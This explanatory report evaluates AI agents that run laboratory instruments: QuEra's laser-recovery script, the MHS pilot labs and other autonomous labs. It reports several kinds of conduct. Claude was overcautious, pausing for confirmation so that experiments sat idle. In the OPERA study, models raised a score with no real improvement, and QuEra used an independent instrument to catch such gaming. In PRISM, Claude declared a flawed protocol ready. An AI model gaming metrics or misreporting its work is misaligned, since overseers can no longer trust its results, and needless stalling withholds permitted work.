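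After a hop, the feedback can hold the laser steady in the wrong mode. If neighbouring modes are 1 GHz apart, the laser is then a million times further from its target than the tolerance allows, but the error signal is again close to zero because it measures only the distance to the nearest stable point. Returning the coarse control to its old position does not fix this. QuEra compares the laser to a ball on a see-saw with dips in it, which stays in the wrong dip when the see-saw is level again. To recover, the controller has to push the coarse control past the point where the laser leaves the wrong mode, then ease off quickly enough to catch the right one. It then has to check the result against an absolute wavelength reference, because the mistake does not show up in the lock itself.

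### How Claude developed the controller

QuEra had automated recovery from common disturbances years earlier, and its public machine, Aquila, is available more than 99% of the time. Severe failures were rarer and needed a specialist, who took five to ten minutes to fix them and sometimes had to drive in at night. Four specialists had written a recovery script for these failures, but QuEra says the script handled only those they had thought to list.

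The new development loop ran on a dedicated test rig. According to noze, which summarises a longer account by QuEra's team on Anthropic's website, the loop had four roles, each filled by a fresh instance of Claude. One proposed a way to make recovery faster or more reliable, a second wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the live laser and logged each step, and the last read the log and decided what to change. The loop ran hundreds of times, partly overnight. By morning the script recovered the laser in about six seconds, with 96% success on the development run.

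Most of the gain came from reorganising the script. The specialists' version repeated the steps a person takes at the bench, always in the same order. Claude turned it into a decision tree that reads the instruments first and selects the next step based on the readings. If the frequency has barely moved, the script adjusts only one or two controls.

The engineers set the scope, decided what would count as proof of success and, according to QuEra, reviewed every step. If the loop ran overnight with nobody present, they must have done at least some of this review afterwards, from the logs. In a separate post about its rules for AI coding tools, QuEra compares an agent to a strong engineer who has just joined the team and needs context before getting access to the control code.

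Claude was sometimes more cautious than the arrangement required. It often stopped to ask for confirmation before an action it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments then sat idle until people came back in the morning. QuEra's team preferred this to an agent that was too bold. Claude knew the rig only through its software, so it could not diagnose hardware failures, and a person still had to deal with them.

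This process produced a deterministic Python script, one of the code files that MHS lets an agent write. Any measured success rate therefore applies to the script, regardless of which model wrote it.

### The recovery test

QuEra then tested the finished script on seven types of fault, causing each one 100 times without giving the script any information about the fault. The script returned the laser to the right frequency in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%. The easier types took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds and the hardest about 10 to 14. In the other five trials the script reported that it had failed, and it never identified a wrong mode as the right one. Avoiding such false locks matters more than speed, because a false lock would let the computer carry on with a laser its atoms do not respond to properly. Even with no false locks in 700 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95%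 confidence.

The success rate has a margin of error as well. For a share of successes p in n trials, the Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for shares near 100%, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 695/700 and n = 700, this gives 99.0% ± 0.7 percentage points, or about 98.3% to 99.7%.

The formula assumes that trials succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful here because QuEra traced all five misses to the same condition of the test rig. If that condition arose once and spoiled five trials in a row, QuEra observed only one episode. One observed episode is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from almost none to about 5.6 episodes in a test of this length. At five misses per episode, the success rate could be as low as 96%. QuEra has not published when the misses happened, so this calculation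 only illustrates how far a shared cause can widen the interval.

QuEra says the misses came from the rig "rather than the software", which is useful to an engineer who has to fix them. Someone waiting to use the computer faces an unlocked laser either way, so 99.3% is a fairer figure than the 100% that comes from excusing the misses. It is unknown how often the condition that caused them would occur on another rig.

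QuEra also has not said which fault types the misses belonged to. If all five were of one type, the success rate for that type would be 95 in 100, with an interval from about 89% to 98%. Even a type with no misses would have a lower bound of only about 96%. The overall figure gives each type the same weight, but some faults will be much more common than others in daily use.

According to noze, the test drew on the same randomised set of disturbances that Claude had used during development. The test was therefore blind in that the script had to identify each fault itself, but it did not measure how the script handles kinds of fault Claude had never encountered.

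Unplanned faults provide some evidence on that. The rig stood in a working laboratory where people walked past, and during the pilot the laser hopped modes on its own 43 times and recovered automatically each time. The Wilson lower bound for 43 successes in 43 attempts is about 92%, so this evidence is statistically weaker than the 700 trials, but more realistic. A specialist taking five to ten minutes per hop would have spent about three and a half to seven hours on them, not counting travel. The real saving may be smaller, because QuEra's older automatic relocking might have handled some of the hops, and QuEra has not reported how many.

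### Tuning the lock

A laser can be locked to the right frequency and still be noisy. The noise depends on the settings of the feedback loop, which determine how strongly the loop reacts to the current error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. QuEra's loop has twelve such settings, and changing one alters the best value of the others. With only ten values for each, there would be a trillion combinations.

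QuEra gave this job to Claude as a separate campaign. After about 12,500 evaluations, Claude reduced the residual frequency noise by a factor of five. The laser also stopped dropping out of lock during unattended runs, including a 19-hour test. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, notes that the agent is still involved in tuning, though not in recovery. The 700 recovery trials therefore don't show how reliable the tuning is.

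An agent that optimises one measurement can find settings that improve the reading without improving the laser. QuEra checked for this with a phase noise analyser, a separate instrument that Claude could not influence. A specialist retuned the same laser from scratch without seeing Claude's settings, and the team measured the laser with each set of settings. Claude's settings performed as well as the specialist's overall and removed a resonance near 220 kHz, a narrow band of extra noise that the manual tune had left in place. Such peaks are easy to miss, and JILA also describes finding a noise spike in a laser that seemed to be running correctly.

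This check supports a more modest claim than the fivefold reduction does. Claude greatly improved on its starting settings and, apart from the one flaw, ended up about level with a specialist who made a fresh attempt. That is still valuable to a company with many lasers and few specialists, because a manual tuning session takes up to half an hour and requires someone to be there.

QuEra then used the agent on a second laser wavelength. Claude worked out the settings in one unattended overnight run, whereas commissioning a new wavelength by hand normally takes weeks. This comparison slightly overstates the agent's advantage, because QuEra says the first campaign took weeks and produced the safety practices and measurements that made the overnight run possible. It is also a single success, so it shows that the method can transfer to another wavelength, but not how often it will.

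### Where the accounts differ

QuEra's publications and the account on Anthropic's website differ on some figures. The table uses noze's summary of the website account.

| | QuEra's publications | Account on Anthropic's website |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write the earlier script | Two to three weeks | Several months |
| Performance of the earlier script | No success rate in the press release | 58% success, about 150 seconds per attempt |
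| Amount of tuning | About 12,500 evaluations | 363 experiments in 16 hours |
| Result of tuning | Residual frequency noise cut fivefold | Error signal cut from 15.7 to 1.55 mV, about tenfold |

Four people wrote the earlier script in both versions, so the estimates of their labor differ by a large factor. Two to three weeks of work by four people is 8 to 12 person-weeks, while even three months would be about 50. The shorter figure might cover only the writing and the longer one the preparation and testing too, but neither company has explained the difference. The shorter figure is safer to use, since QuEra employed the people and a longer time would have made Claude's achievement look better.

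The tuning figures may both be correct. An error signal in millivolts and frequency noise are different measurements and need not fall by the same factor. One "experiment" could also contain many "evaluations", or the numbers could come from different runs. Neither company has reported the combined result, that Claude cut the noise tenfold in 12,500 evaluations.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether QuEra measured the old script's 58% success rate on the same seven fault types. If it did, failures fell from 42 in every 100 attempts to fewer than one. Otherwise, the improvement could be larger or smaller.

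No one outside the two companies has repeated the measurements. The trade press and the blogs work from the companies' statements, although *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* compared those statements and found the conflicts over the script and the noise. The companies have other ties. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (October 2026) came from a project that Anthropic's Alek Kemeny mentored and whose collaborators included Mikhail Lukin of Harvard and QuEra. QuEra also has a reason to present the results well, because it sells computers to customers who would rather not employ a laser specialist. None of this makes the figures wrong, and QuEra did publish the pauses and the failed diagnoses.

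### What the trial isolates

The 700 trials tested a script that Claude wrote while working through MHS, and they are good evidence that the script recovers this laser from the faults tested. They do not show how much MHS contributed, because QuEra did not also have the same agent work on the same rig through ordinary drivers. A laboratory deciding whether to adopt the standard would want that comparison, with set-up hours, development runs and dangerous commands recorded in both cases.

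MHS may have helped mainly by making it acceptable to let the agent run expensive equipment unsupervised. Hundreds of overnight runs would be hard to justify without something like MHS's enforced limits and emergency stops.

Other software can also provide such protection. In June 2026, researchers at the Duke Quantum Center and the National Quantum Laboratory (QLab) described an agent that writes code directly for ARTIQ, an existing control system for quantum experiments. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), an operator typed short requests in plain English, such as a request to cool a trapped ion with a particular laser, and the agent wrote and ran the sequence. When the operator asked for a faster cycle, the agent switched to a different cooling method. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* presents the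 safety layer as a way to let an AI write its own code without endangering the hardware, which is also the purpose of MHS. An agent evidently does not need MHS to control delicate lasers, although the two projects cannot be ranked because they used different equipment and tests.

The trial also doesn't show how much the result depended on using a language model. The specialists who wrote the first script might have found a decision tree themselves if they had been able to run hundreds of experiments overnight. Other kinds of machine learning can also keep quantum hardware stable. *Towards a quantum computer that learns from its errors* (Sivak and Klimov, 2026) describes how Google used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to let a quantum computer adapt continuously to drift during long computations. QuEra compared Claude's work with that of a person and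 an older script, but not with a method like this.

QuEra claims that "little or no expert guidance is required" after the pilot. That is plausible for relocking this laser but premature for the whole machine. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* notes that the pilot covered one subsystem and that QuEra gave no test results for any other. *Anthropic's Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that even the laser script had run only on the test rig and that QuEra had yet to install it on a working quantum processor.

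## Case reports from biology and microscopy laboratories

Five other early users tried MHS in biology, and four of them published far fewer measurements than QuEra did. Most of the reports describe one set-up and a few runs. Like medical case reports, they are useful because they record that something worked once, and often what went wrong, but they don't show how often either would happen elsewhere.

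### Genentech: setting the speed of a pipette

The protein assay at Genentech is accurate only if the liquid handler moves the same volume every time. A pipette that draws liquid too fast can take in air or leave some of the liquid behind, and the best speed depends on the liquid. Genentech asked Claude to find the best speed for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a protein from cow's blood that laboratories use as a reference. Albumin solution is more viscous than water and foams easily.

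An expert had made the same transfers on the same plate, and Claude had to get the robot's results as close to the expert's as possible. It measured the gap as a root mean square error,

RMSE = √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n)

where xᵢ is the robot's result in one comparison, yᵢ is the expert's, and n is the number of comparisons. Because the formula squares each gap, one large miss counts for more than several small ones. According to noze, Claude settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water, with an error of 0.016, and 10 for albumin, with an error of 0.181. At those speeds, 100 microlitres of water takes 0.7 seconds and the same volume of albumin takes ten.

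Genentech's automation experts considered both speeds reasonable for their equipment. The errors are harder to judge. The albumin error is eleven times the water error, and noze gives no unit for either. If they are in the plate reader's units of absorbance, 0.181 is large enough to distort the result for a weak sample. Genentech would also need to know how much the expert's own transfers varied, because that variation limits how closely the robot can match the expert. And because the expert was the target, the robot could not score better than the expert even if it performed better.

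Claude recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect liquid. Bubbles were harder to handle because they caused several different errors, and Claude mistook them for a software fault. A bubble takes up room in the tip, so the pipette draws too little liquid. It also gives the level sensor a false surface and spoils the final optical reading. Retrying makes sense after a missed tip, but in a foaming well it made all of these errors more likely.

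### Carnegie Mellon: a dye in place of a drug

The Carnegie Mellon team connected a CyBio FeliX liquid handler, a Varioskan LUX plate reader, a Spinnaker robotic arm and several cameras across three computers. noze describes how the instruments accept instructions in different ways. The arm's scheduling program watches a folder and runs any job file that appears there. The liquid handler takes scripts only through ActiveX/COM, an old Microsoft method for letting one Windows program control another. The plate reader can be controlled only through its on-screen program, so the driver has to operate that program. The team checked that the system would refuse to start under six deliberate faults, then ran an experiment.

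The team ran a dose-response experiment, which measures how an effect changes with the amount of a substance. The liquid handler prepared the doses by serial dilution, repeatedly diluting a strong solution by the same factor. If each step halves the concentration, a solution of 200 micrograms per millilitre falls to 200/2ᵏ micrograms per millilitre after k steps. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* notes that the team used a coloured dye instead of a drug to keep the demonstration safe and easy to see.

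The first run started at 200 micrograms per millilitre, and the readings saturated at the highest concentrations. The agent fitted a curve to them and got an R² below 0.9. R² is the share of the variation in the readings that the curve accounts for, so a perfect fit scores 1. The agent rejected the result, discarded the plate, and ran a fresh one that started at 100 micrograms per millilitre. The new fit was good, and the agent accepted it. The team had designed the workflow to let the agent make this decision, and nobody intervened.

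An invented example shows why a lower starting concentration helps. Suppose the dye's true absorbance is 0.02 for each microgram per millilitre, but the reader cannot register more than 2. Five twofold dilutions starting at 200 micrograms per millilitre should read 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, but the reader records the first as 2. A straight line fitted to those readings has an R² of 0.77. If the series starts at 100, every reading is within range and R² is 1.

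A plateau in a dye's curve almost certainly means that the signal has exceeded the reader's range, but a plateau in a drug's curve often shows the drug's maximum effect, which higher doses can't exceed. Researchers run the experiment partly to find that maximum, and an agent that treated every plateau as a measurement error could discard it. The dye run shows that the agent can notice a poor fit and correct a known cause, but it didn't test whether the agent can tell the two kinds of plateau apart.

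Anthropic reports that the team ran these experiments "about three times faster than before". It does not specify whether "before" means work by hand or the same machines operated separately, and it is unclear whether the figure includes the discarded plate. If it doesn't, and a skilled person would have chosen the right range on the first plate, the team's two plates took two-thirds of the earlier time, so the experiment was only one and a half times faster.

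### Janelia: seven programs and one dictionary

Virginie Ruetten, a scientist in Janelia's Ahrens lab, studies how sleep helps the body recover from stress. She images zebrafish with a two-photon microscope, which builds a picture by scanning a laser through living tissue. To run her rig, she used to have to start seven programs from different vendors in a fixed order. The detectors ran in MATLAB, a programming environment, and the cameras ran in other software.

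MHS keeps the whole rig's state in one dictionary, a table of names and current values such as the laser's power and the stage's position. The table is held in shared memory, which several programs can use directly. Arco Bast developed this method in Janelia's Spruston lab, and MHS grew out of it when Bast began working with Anthropic's Alek Kemeny.

A new camera's driver only has to add entries to the table. The programs that run the laser and the stage need no changes, and any program that needs the camera's data can look it up. Ruetten reports that the effort of adding a device therefore no longer grows with the number of devices. Each device still needs a driver, but the tenth takes about as much work to add as the second.

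Shared memory is also fast. Bast told Buntz that devices on MHS communicate "at bare-metal speed", meaning with almost no software in between. The speed makes little difference to the agent, which may take seconds to choose an action. It matters more to devices that react to one another, such as a camera that must take its picture the moment the stage stops. Programs can share memory this way only on a single computer, so a set-up like Carnegie Mellon's also has to pass the values over a network, as EPICS does.

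Bast has used MHS to steer a microscope across a sample of neurons, change its depth and capture side views in real time. Once the devices are connected, Bast says, "running an experiment looks like asking Claude to start it". Ruetten values the limit on laser power, which stops an agent from accidentally using a beam strong enough to destroy the fluorescent molecules that make the cells visible. This damage, called bleaching, also depends on how long the light stays on, so an agent could still cause it at a permitted power by imaging the same spot for too long.

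Of the five pilots, Janelia's has the clearest explanation of why the standard itself should save work. It is also the least independent, because the laboratory designed the method around its own microscopes. Neither Ruetten nor Bast has published the number of experiments per week before and after the change.

### University of Washington: a student's six instruments

Zihao Song is a doctoral student in the Baker and Pinglay labs at the University of Washington. According to Song's account in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, automation is attractive because designing a protein on a computer can cost about a cent, while testing one at the bench costs about $100 and takes a week of labour. Song had tried to automate the bench work before, but gave up after weeks of effort.

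Song used MHS to connect six instruments, including a robotic arm built on LeRobot, the open-source robotics library from the AI company Hugging Face. A dashboard lets Song monitor them remotely, and the arm and a liquid handler can now pass plates to each other without colliding. Song also had an agent supervise a qPCR, in which each cycle at most doubles the target DNA until the reagents start to run out and growth levels off. The run needs to stop once there is enough DNA but before unwanted copies can build up, and the right number of cycles depends on how much DNA is in the sample.

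According to Anthropic's summary, the agent halts the procedure at the right moment. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* gives a fuller account, in which the agent recognises the pattern in the curve and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher says yes, the agent ends the reaction and cools the sample to 4 °C. The agent does the monitoring, but a person still has to decide quickly, because a cycle often lasts only a minute or two. Song also described changing plates at 4 a.m. A robotic arm can take over that job, but if the agent waits for an answer, someone still has to be awake to give it.

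Song has not reported how many runs the agent supervised or how often its suggestion matched an expert's. An ordinary program could also watch the curve and stop at a set brightness, so a useful test would compare the agent with such a program. The effect on the $100 figure is also unknown. Connecting instruments can reduce the labour cost, but not the price of the chemicals.

### Tetsuwan: portable protocols and a better pipetting model

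Tetsuwan Scientific sells ResearchOS, an automation platform for biology laboratories. The company connected the platform to MHS and ran a qPCR for a citizen science project on pollution in San Pedro Creek, California. A scientist using ResearchOS can write "spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes" without naming a centrifuge. The platform looks for a suitable one on the network and converts the instruction into that machine's settings.

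The example doesn't transfer directly between centrifuges, because a wider rotor applies more force at the same speed. To reproduce the treatment, the platform needs the rotor radius the scientist had in mind, unless the protocol states the force instead. An MHS reference file could supply the radius for the machine the platform selects, but not for the one the protocol came from.

During the creek project, a camera spotted bubbles in a tube of reagents, the same problem that had confused Claude at Genentech. This time the system searched for connected devices that could help and suggested spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge. The camera may explain the difference, since it recorded the bubbles, whereas Claude at Genentech had to work from error reports. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* compared Anthropic's account of the recovery with Tetsuwan's and found that Anthropic had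 left out the operator who carried the sample to the centrifuge and back after the system sent a Slack message.

Tetsuwan's other project has the most data of the five pilots. The ResearchOS compiler, which turns a written protocol into instructions for machines, has to predict how precisely a pipette will deliver each volume. To improve those predictions, Tetsuwan measured 9,143 dispenses of four liquids under 1,508 conditions, or about six per condition. A standard deviation calculated from six repeats has an uncertainty of about 30%, so the company had to combine many conditions to detect a modest improvement.

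About a third of the variation came not from pipetting but from evaporation, which is faster in the wells at the edge of a plate. Tetsuwan randomised the order of the dispenses so that time and position would not favour one setting over another, and filled every well to the same volume in advance. It also subtracted background readings and excluded bubbles. The company says designing these controls took more effort than the model did.

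The finished model predicted the precision of multi-dispensing, in which a pipette draws liquid once and delivers it in several portions, about 12% more accurately than the manufacturer's specification. The two published versions disagree on how often it won. noze, working from the account on Anthropic's website, gives 31 of 45 runs and a p-value of about 0.001. Tetsuwan's own report has 33 of 45 and about 0.003. The p-value comes from a sign test, which gives the probability of at least w wins in n comparisons if each were a coin toss:

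P = Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed from k = w to n

For 33 wins, the p-value is 0.0012, or 0.0025 if the test also counts equally lopsided losses. Both published p-values therefore fit 33 wins, while 31 wins would give 0.008 or 0.016. The 33 is probably correct and the 31 a mistake. Chance is unlikely to explain either number.

The manufacturer's specification was a fairly weak baseline, though. It has to cover every pipetting head of a given type and many liquids, so a model fitted to measurements from one laboratory should beat it there. The result is good evidence about Tetsuwan's compiler but little evidence about MHS, because other software could have sent the same commands to the liquid handler.

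### Selected partners and missing comparisons

Anthropic chose the partners, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic AI tool conducts physical scientific experiments* describes them as a small group. They were unusually well prepared: Genentech has automation experts, Tetsuwan sells automation, Janelia helped create the standard, and Song had already tried to connect the instruments. A laboratory with no programmer and no experience with robots might get very different results. Anthropic has not published the number of laboratories that tried MHS without getting a useful result, so nobody can calculate a success rate across users.

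The partners were fairly candid about failures, which makes their reports more believable. Genentech described how Claude made a fault worse, and Tetsuwan disclosed that evaporation had contaminated its measurements. But these examples don't show how often failures occurred. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* asks future trials to publish every run, including excluded runs, and to report the types of failure and how much human help each run needed. Even Tetsuwan, with its thousands of dispenses, has not published a count of failures for the creek project.

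No partner ran a control by doing the same work on the same instruments without MHS. Genentech compared Claude with an expert and Tetsuwan compared its model with a specification, but neither comparison tested the standard. None of the reports contains a new scientific finding that depended on MHS. Genentech tuned a routine assay, Carnegie Mellon measured a dye, and the accounts of the creek project do not include a result about the pollution. This isn't surprising for pilots that finished before the launch, and a tool can be valuable to science without making a discovery. But these reports do not yet support claims that MHS speeds up discovery, as opposed to laboratory work.

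### Time saved by the standard and by the model

The set-up times are the strongest part of the partners' case, but their comparisons are loose.

| Job | Reported time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon: three instruments and cameras | About eight hours | The several weeks a vendor usually takes |
| Washington: six instruments | Under a week | Earlier attempts that Song abandoned after weeks |
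| Janelia: one more camera on a working rig | Minutes | A job of several days, by Ruetten's account |

The several weeks a vendor would take probably include waiting for quotations and visits, while the eight hours seem to be working time. The sources also differ on what those hours covered. According to noze, they went to writing the drivers and the coordinating software, while *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* also includes running the experiment through to a finished curve.

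Even so, eight hours is quick and would change which experiments are worth automating. If automation saves two hours per run, a laboratory recovers the time spent on an eight-hour set-up after four runs, but needs 60 runs to recover 120 hours. Research laboratories often change a procedure before they have run it 60 times.

How much of this is due to MHS is a separate matter, because the partners adopted the standard and a capable coding model together. Let A be the time a programmer needs without MHS, B the time an agent needs without it, and C the time an agent needs with it. The total saving is then

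A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

where A − B is the model's share and B − C is the standard's. For Carnegie Mellon, C is about eight hours. If A is 120 hours, the total saving is 112. If the agent would have needed 12 hours without MHS, the standard saved four of those 112 hours. If it would have needed 80, the standard saved 72. Nobody has measured B.

Judging by hints in the reports, the model probably accounts for most of the time saved in a laboratory's first set-up. Carnegie Mellon and Song wrote their drivers from scratch, so neither gained from reusing other people's work, which is the main way a shared standard saves time. MHS also can't have done much to shorten the job of operating a plate reader through its on-screen program. Anthropic says many developers already use Claude Code, its programming agent, with individual pieces of equipment, so agents can do at least part of this work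 without MHS. Bast told Buntz that "the setup is accelerated by the agent".

The standard probably accounts for more of the benefit when a laboratory adds to a system that already works. At Janelia, for example, the shared dictionary means the other programs don't have to change when the laboratory adds a camera. A laboratory could get that benefit without an AI model, though an agent would still help write the new camera's driver.

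Carnegie Mellon plans to publish its drivers. A second laboratory with the same liquid handler, reader and arm could then give one agent those drivers, have another start from the manufacturers' interfaces, and compare the working hours each needs. This would be the first measurement of how much time the standard saves.

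## Experiments and operating results from other autonomous laboratories

Software was choosing and running laboratory experiments long before MHS, and several research groups have connected AI agents to instruments in other ways. Some of these groups published data that most of the MHS pilots lack, including repeated runs, failure rates and comparisons with other methods. Their results help to show how much of the difficulty comes from connecting agents to instruments.

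### How the loop works

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the software in a self-driving laboratory uses a model of current knowledge to select each experiment, then updates the model with the results.

Many laboratories select experiments by Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the result μ(x) of each possible experiment x and attaches an uncertainty σ(x) to the prediction. One common rule picks the experiment with the highest value of

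μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ sets how much weight the laboratory gives to exploring. Suppose a model predicts a yield of 70 ± 2% for a reaction at 60 °C, where the laboratory already has data, and 64 ± 10% at 80 °C, where it has none. With κ = 1 the scores are 72 and 74, so the laboratory tries 80 °C. With κ = 0.5 they are 71 and 69, and it stays at 60 °C.

According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), physical problems break the experimental loop more often than a poor rule for selecting experiments, which is rarely the cause. The software may propose mixtures that separate into layers or clog the dispenser, or rely on a model that no longer fits because an instrument has drifted or the reagents have aged.

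### From Adam to the A-Lab

In 2009, Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales reported an early closed loop in which a robot scientist, Adam, studied yeast. Biologists knew that yeast must contain certain enzymes but not which genes produced them. Adam's software proposed candidate genes, and its robots grew strains that lacked those genes and compared their growth. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the researchers checked its conclusions by hand. A successor, Eve, applied the same approach to drug discovery.

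In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool described a robot that drove around an ordinary laboratory and used instruments built for people. It varied ten ingredients to search for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light. In eight days it ran 688 experiments and found mixtures about six times as active as the ones it started with.

Coscientist, the GPT-4 system that read vendors' documentation, brought language models into laboratory automation in 2023. Its developers tested it on six tasks, including optimising a widely used type of reaction that joins carbon atoms, and called it semi-autonomous. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* cautions against crediting the language model with everything autonomous laboratories do, since schedulers, calibrated instruments and error-handling routines supply much of the autonomy.

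The A-Lab in Berkeley, also from 2023, became the subject of the best-known dispute in the field. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared each pattern with the one expected for the target compound. The team reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days, and described them as new materials.

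A group including the chemists Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London examined the patterns and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new. The predictions had assigned each metal its own positions in the crystal. The critics argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the product was probably a known compound in which two metals share the same positions at random. The two arrangements can produce almost the same main peaks and differ only in weak extra ones, which the A-Lab's software could not judge reliably. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

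The robots worked as intended, but the analysis was flawed. An analysis error does more harm in a closed loop than in a single experiment because the software uses the wrong result to choose what to do next.

In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem in three simulated optical experiments. Language models chose each step and received a score computed from the data, while the researchers used a hidden reference to check whether the experiment had improved. When the models received only the score, 23.6–39.0% of their decisions raised it without any physical improvement. The share fell to 0.9–1.9% when they also received separate readings of specific physical conditions, such as how much light fell outside the intended area. QuEra guarded against the same problem by checking Claude's laser settings with an instrument Claude could not influence.

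Later laboratories have extended the loop to other fields and given language models more of the work. SAMPLE, published in 2024, designed, built and tested proteins in repeated cycles. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025) describes agents that store and reuse an operator's corrections at X-ray stations and self-driving laboratories. It concludes that full automation would need further safeguards.

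### Tests of agents on instruments

*Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 tasks using a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. GPT-4o completed 65% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 about 33%. GPT-4o's most common errors were in the code it wrote to control the microscope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o, although it had led earlier tests of materials knowledge.

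The researchers suspected that their own software was limiting Claude's performance, so they connected Claude through MCP instead. The results were about the same. All these models date from 2024 and the percentages are out of date, but this is one of the few comparisons that changed the connection while keeping the same model.

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The team rebuilt 37 physics experiments as virtual instruments that return recorded data. Ten combinations of model and agent software each attempted every experiment five times, for 1,850 runs. The agents connected to the instruments through MCP, and another language model graded their work.

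Every combination met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement, such as finding the right instrument and setting up a series of readings, but only 28–46% of the criteria for analysis, such as extracting a physical quantity from those readings. Errors in quantitative analysis accounted for 36% of what the agents missed, and mistakes in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5%.

When Cai and colleagues then removed the instruments and gave the agents clean data, Opus 4.6's analysis score rose from 46% to 79%. Part of the difficulty therefore came from running the instruments, which fills the model's context with commands and can produce flawed data.

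The virtual instruments all had uniform drivers and lacked most effects of ageing and drift, so the test resembles a laboratory where someone has already solved the problem of connecting instruments. The agents still failed more than half of the analysis criteria. A standard like MHS could make such a laboratory easier to build, but it would not prevent most of these errors.

A uniform connection also does not guarantee that an agent will use the devices in a sensible order. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) gave six models a plan for a qPCR at Argonne National Laboratory, along with descriptions of each robot's commands and constraints, which served a similar purpose to MHS reference files. Five of the models left out the commands that open the heating machine and the plate reader, so on real equipment the arm would have pushed a plate against a closed device. Only GPT-5 wrote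 a correct sequence on the first attempt.

A physics simulation detected the collisions, and most of the models fixed them after one or two rounds of error messages. Asking a model to check its own work was less effective. In a harder task with two plates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and solved a scheduling conflict, then declared the protocol ready even though the protocol still put plates into closed devices.

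Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out the step that peels the seal off the plate, but its protocol still passed the simulation because leaving the seal on causes no collision. A researcher spotted the omission. After human review, PRISM ran one qPCR test on the real robots, and the readings matched those from the same test done by hand.

One first attempt per model on one protocol is too little data to estimate a failure rate. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) report in *From Prompts to Protocols* that an agent with built-in automatic validation had a higher success rate, producing a correct protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time across three simulated laboratories. Both results suggest that checks outside the model are useful, though neither study measured how often a checked protocol fails on real machines.

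### An agent with a real instrument and a fixed budget

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) reported a test on a real instrument in Toronto that separates a mixture into its components and weighs their molecules. The team prepared a plate of 28 wells, with six oxidising agents at four strengths each and four controls, to find which produced the largest amount of an orange dye.

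People set the limits of the campaign, including the method, the permitted wells and the number of measurements. Within those limits, the agent submitted samples, read the results and chose what to repeat. It worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher. The software rejected 12 of its requests, all in the first 52 minutes. The measurements gave usable data for 26 of the 28 wells, and the agent flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. Three chemists agreed with its identification of the product. Potassium permanganate clearly performed best.

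The limits were not enforced as strictly as the design intended. Partway through, the researcher raised the budget from 20 measurements to 30 so that every well would be measured. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so someone wrote the new limit directly into the database, bypassing the approval process.

Because the agent had to measure every well, this run did not test how well it chose. Liu and colleagues tested that afterwards by replaying the stored data. The agent reached the best well at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. The random figure follows from

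(n + 1)/2

with n = 28.

Random order is a weak opponent, however. Consider a rule that needs no chemistry: measure each of the six agents once at a random strength, then measure the best one at its other three strengths. If permanganate beats the rest at every strength, there is a one-in-four chance that the first permanganate well is already the best, and it comes up after 3.5 measurements on average. Otherwise the best well comes up after eight on average. The overall average is

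0.25 × 3.5 + 0.75 × 8 ≈ 6.9

which is about as good as the agent. The campaign is stronger evidence that an agent can run a real instrument within limits and interpret the output than that it chooses experiments well.

Agents do much worse when they also have to handle the apparatus. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 35 experiments with a simulated robot arm. The agents were given a goal, such as measuring the strength of an acid, but no procedure. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded 41.4% of the time. On five of the tasks, three agents went from at most 20% success to at least 70% when software carried out every physical operation. Most MHS set-ups avoid this problem because liquid handlers and plate readers already perform the physical steps reliably.

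Even with that help, the agents were often careless experimenters. Some took too few readings, and in tasks that required finding the best possible design, 80% of runs measured at most one design. Robots do better on movements that people have shown them. In *BioAgent* (2026), a two-armed laboratory robot trained on human demonstrations performed 17 skills without failure in 50 trials each, though it failed a total of 39 times on its remaining skills.

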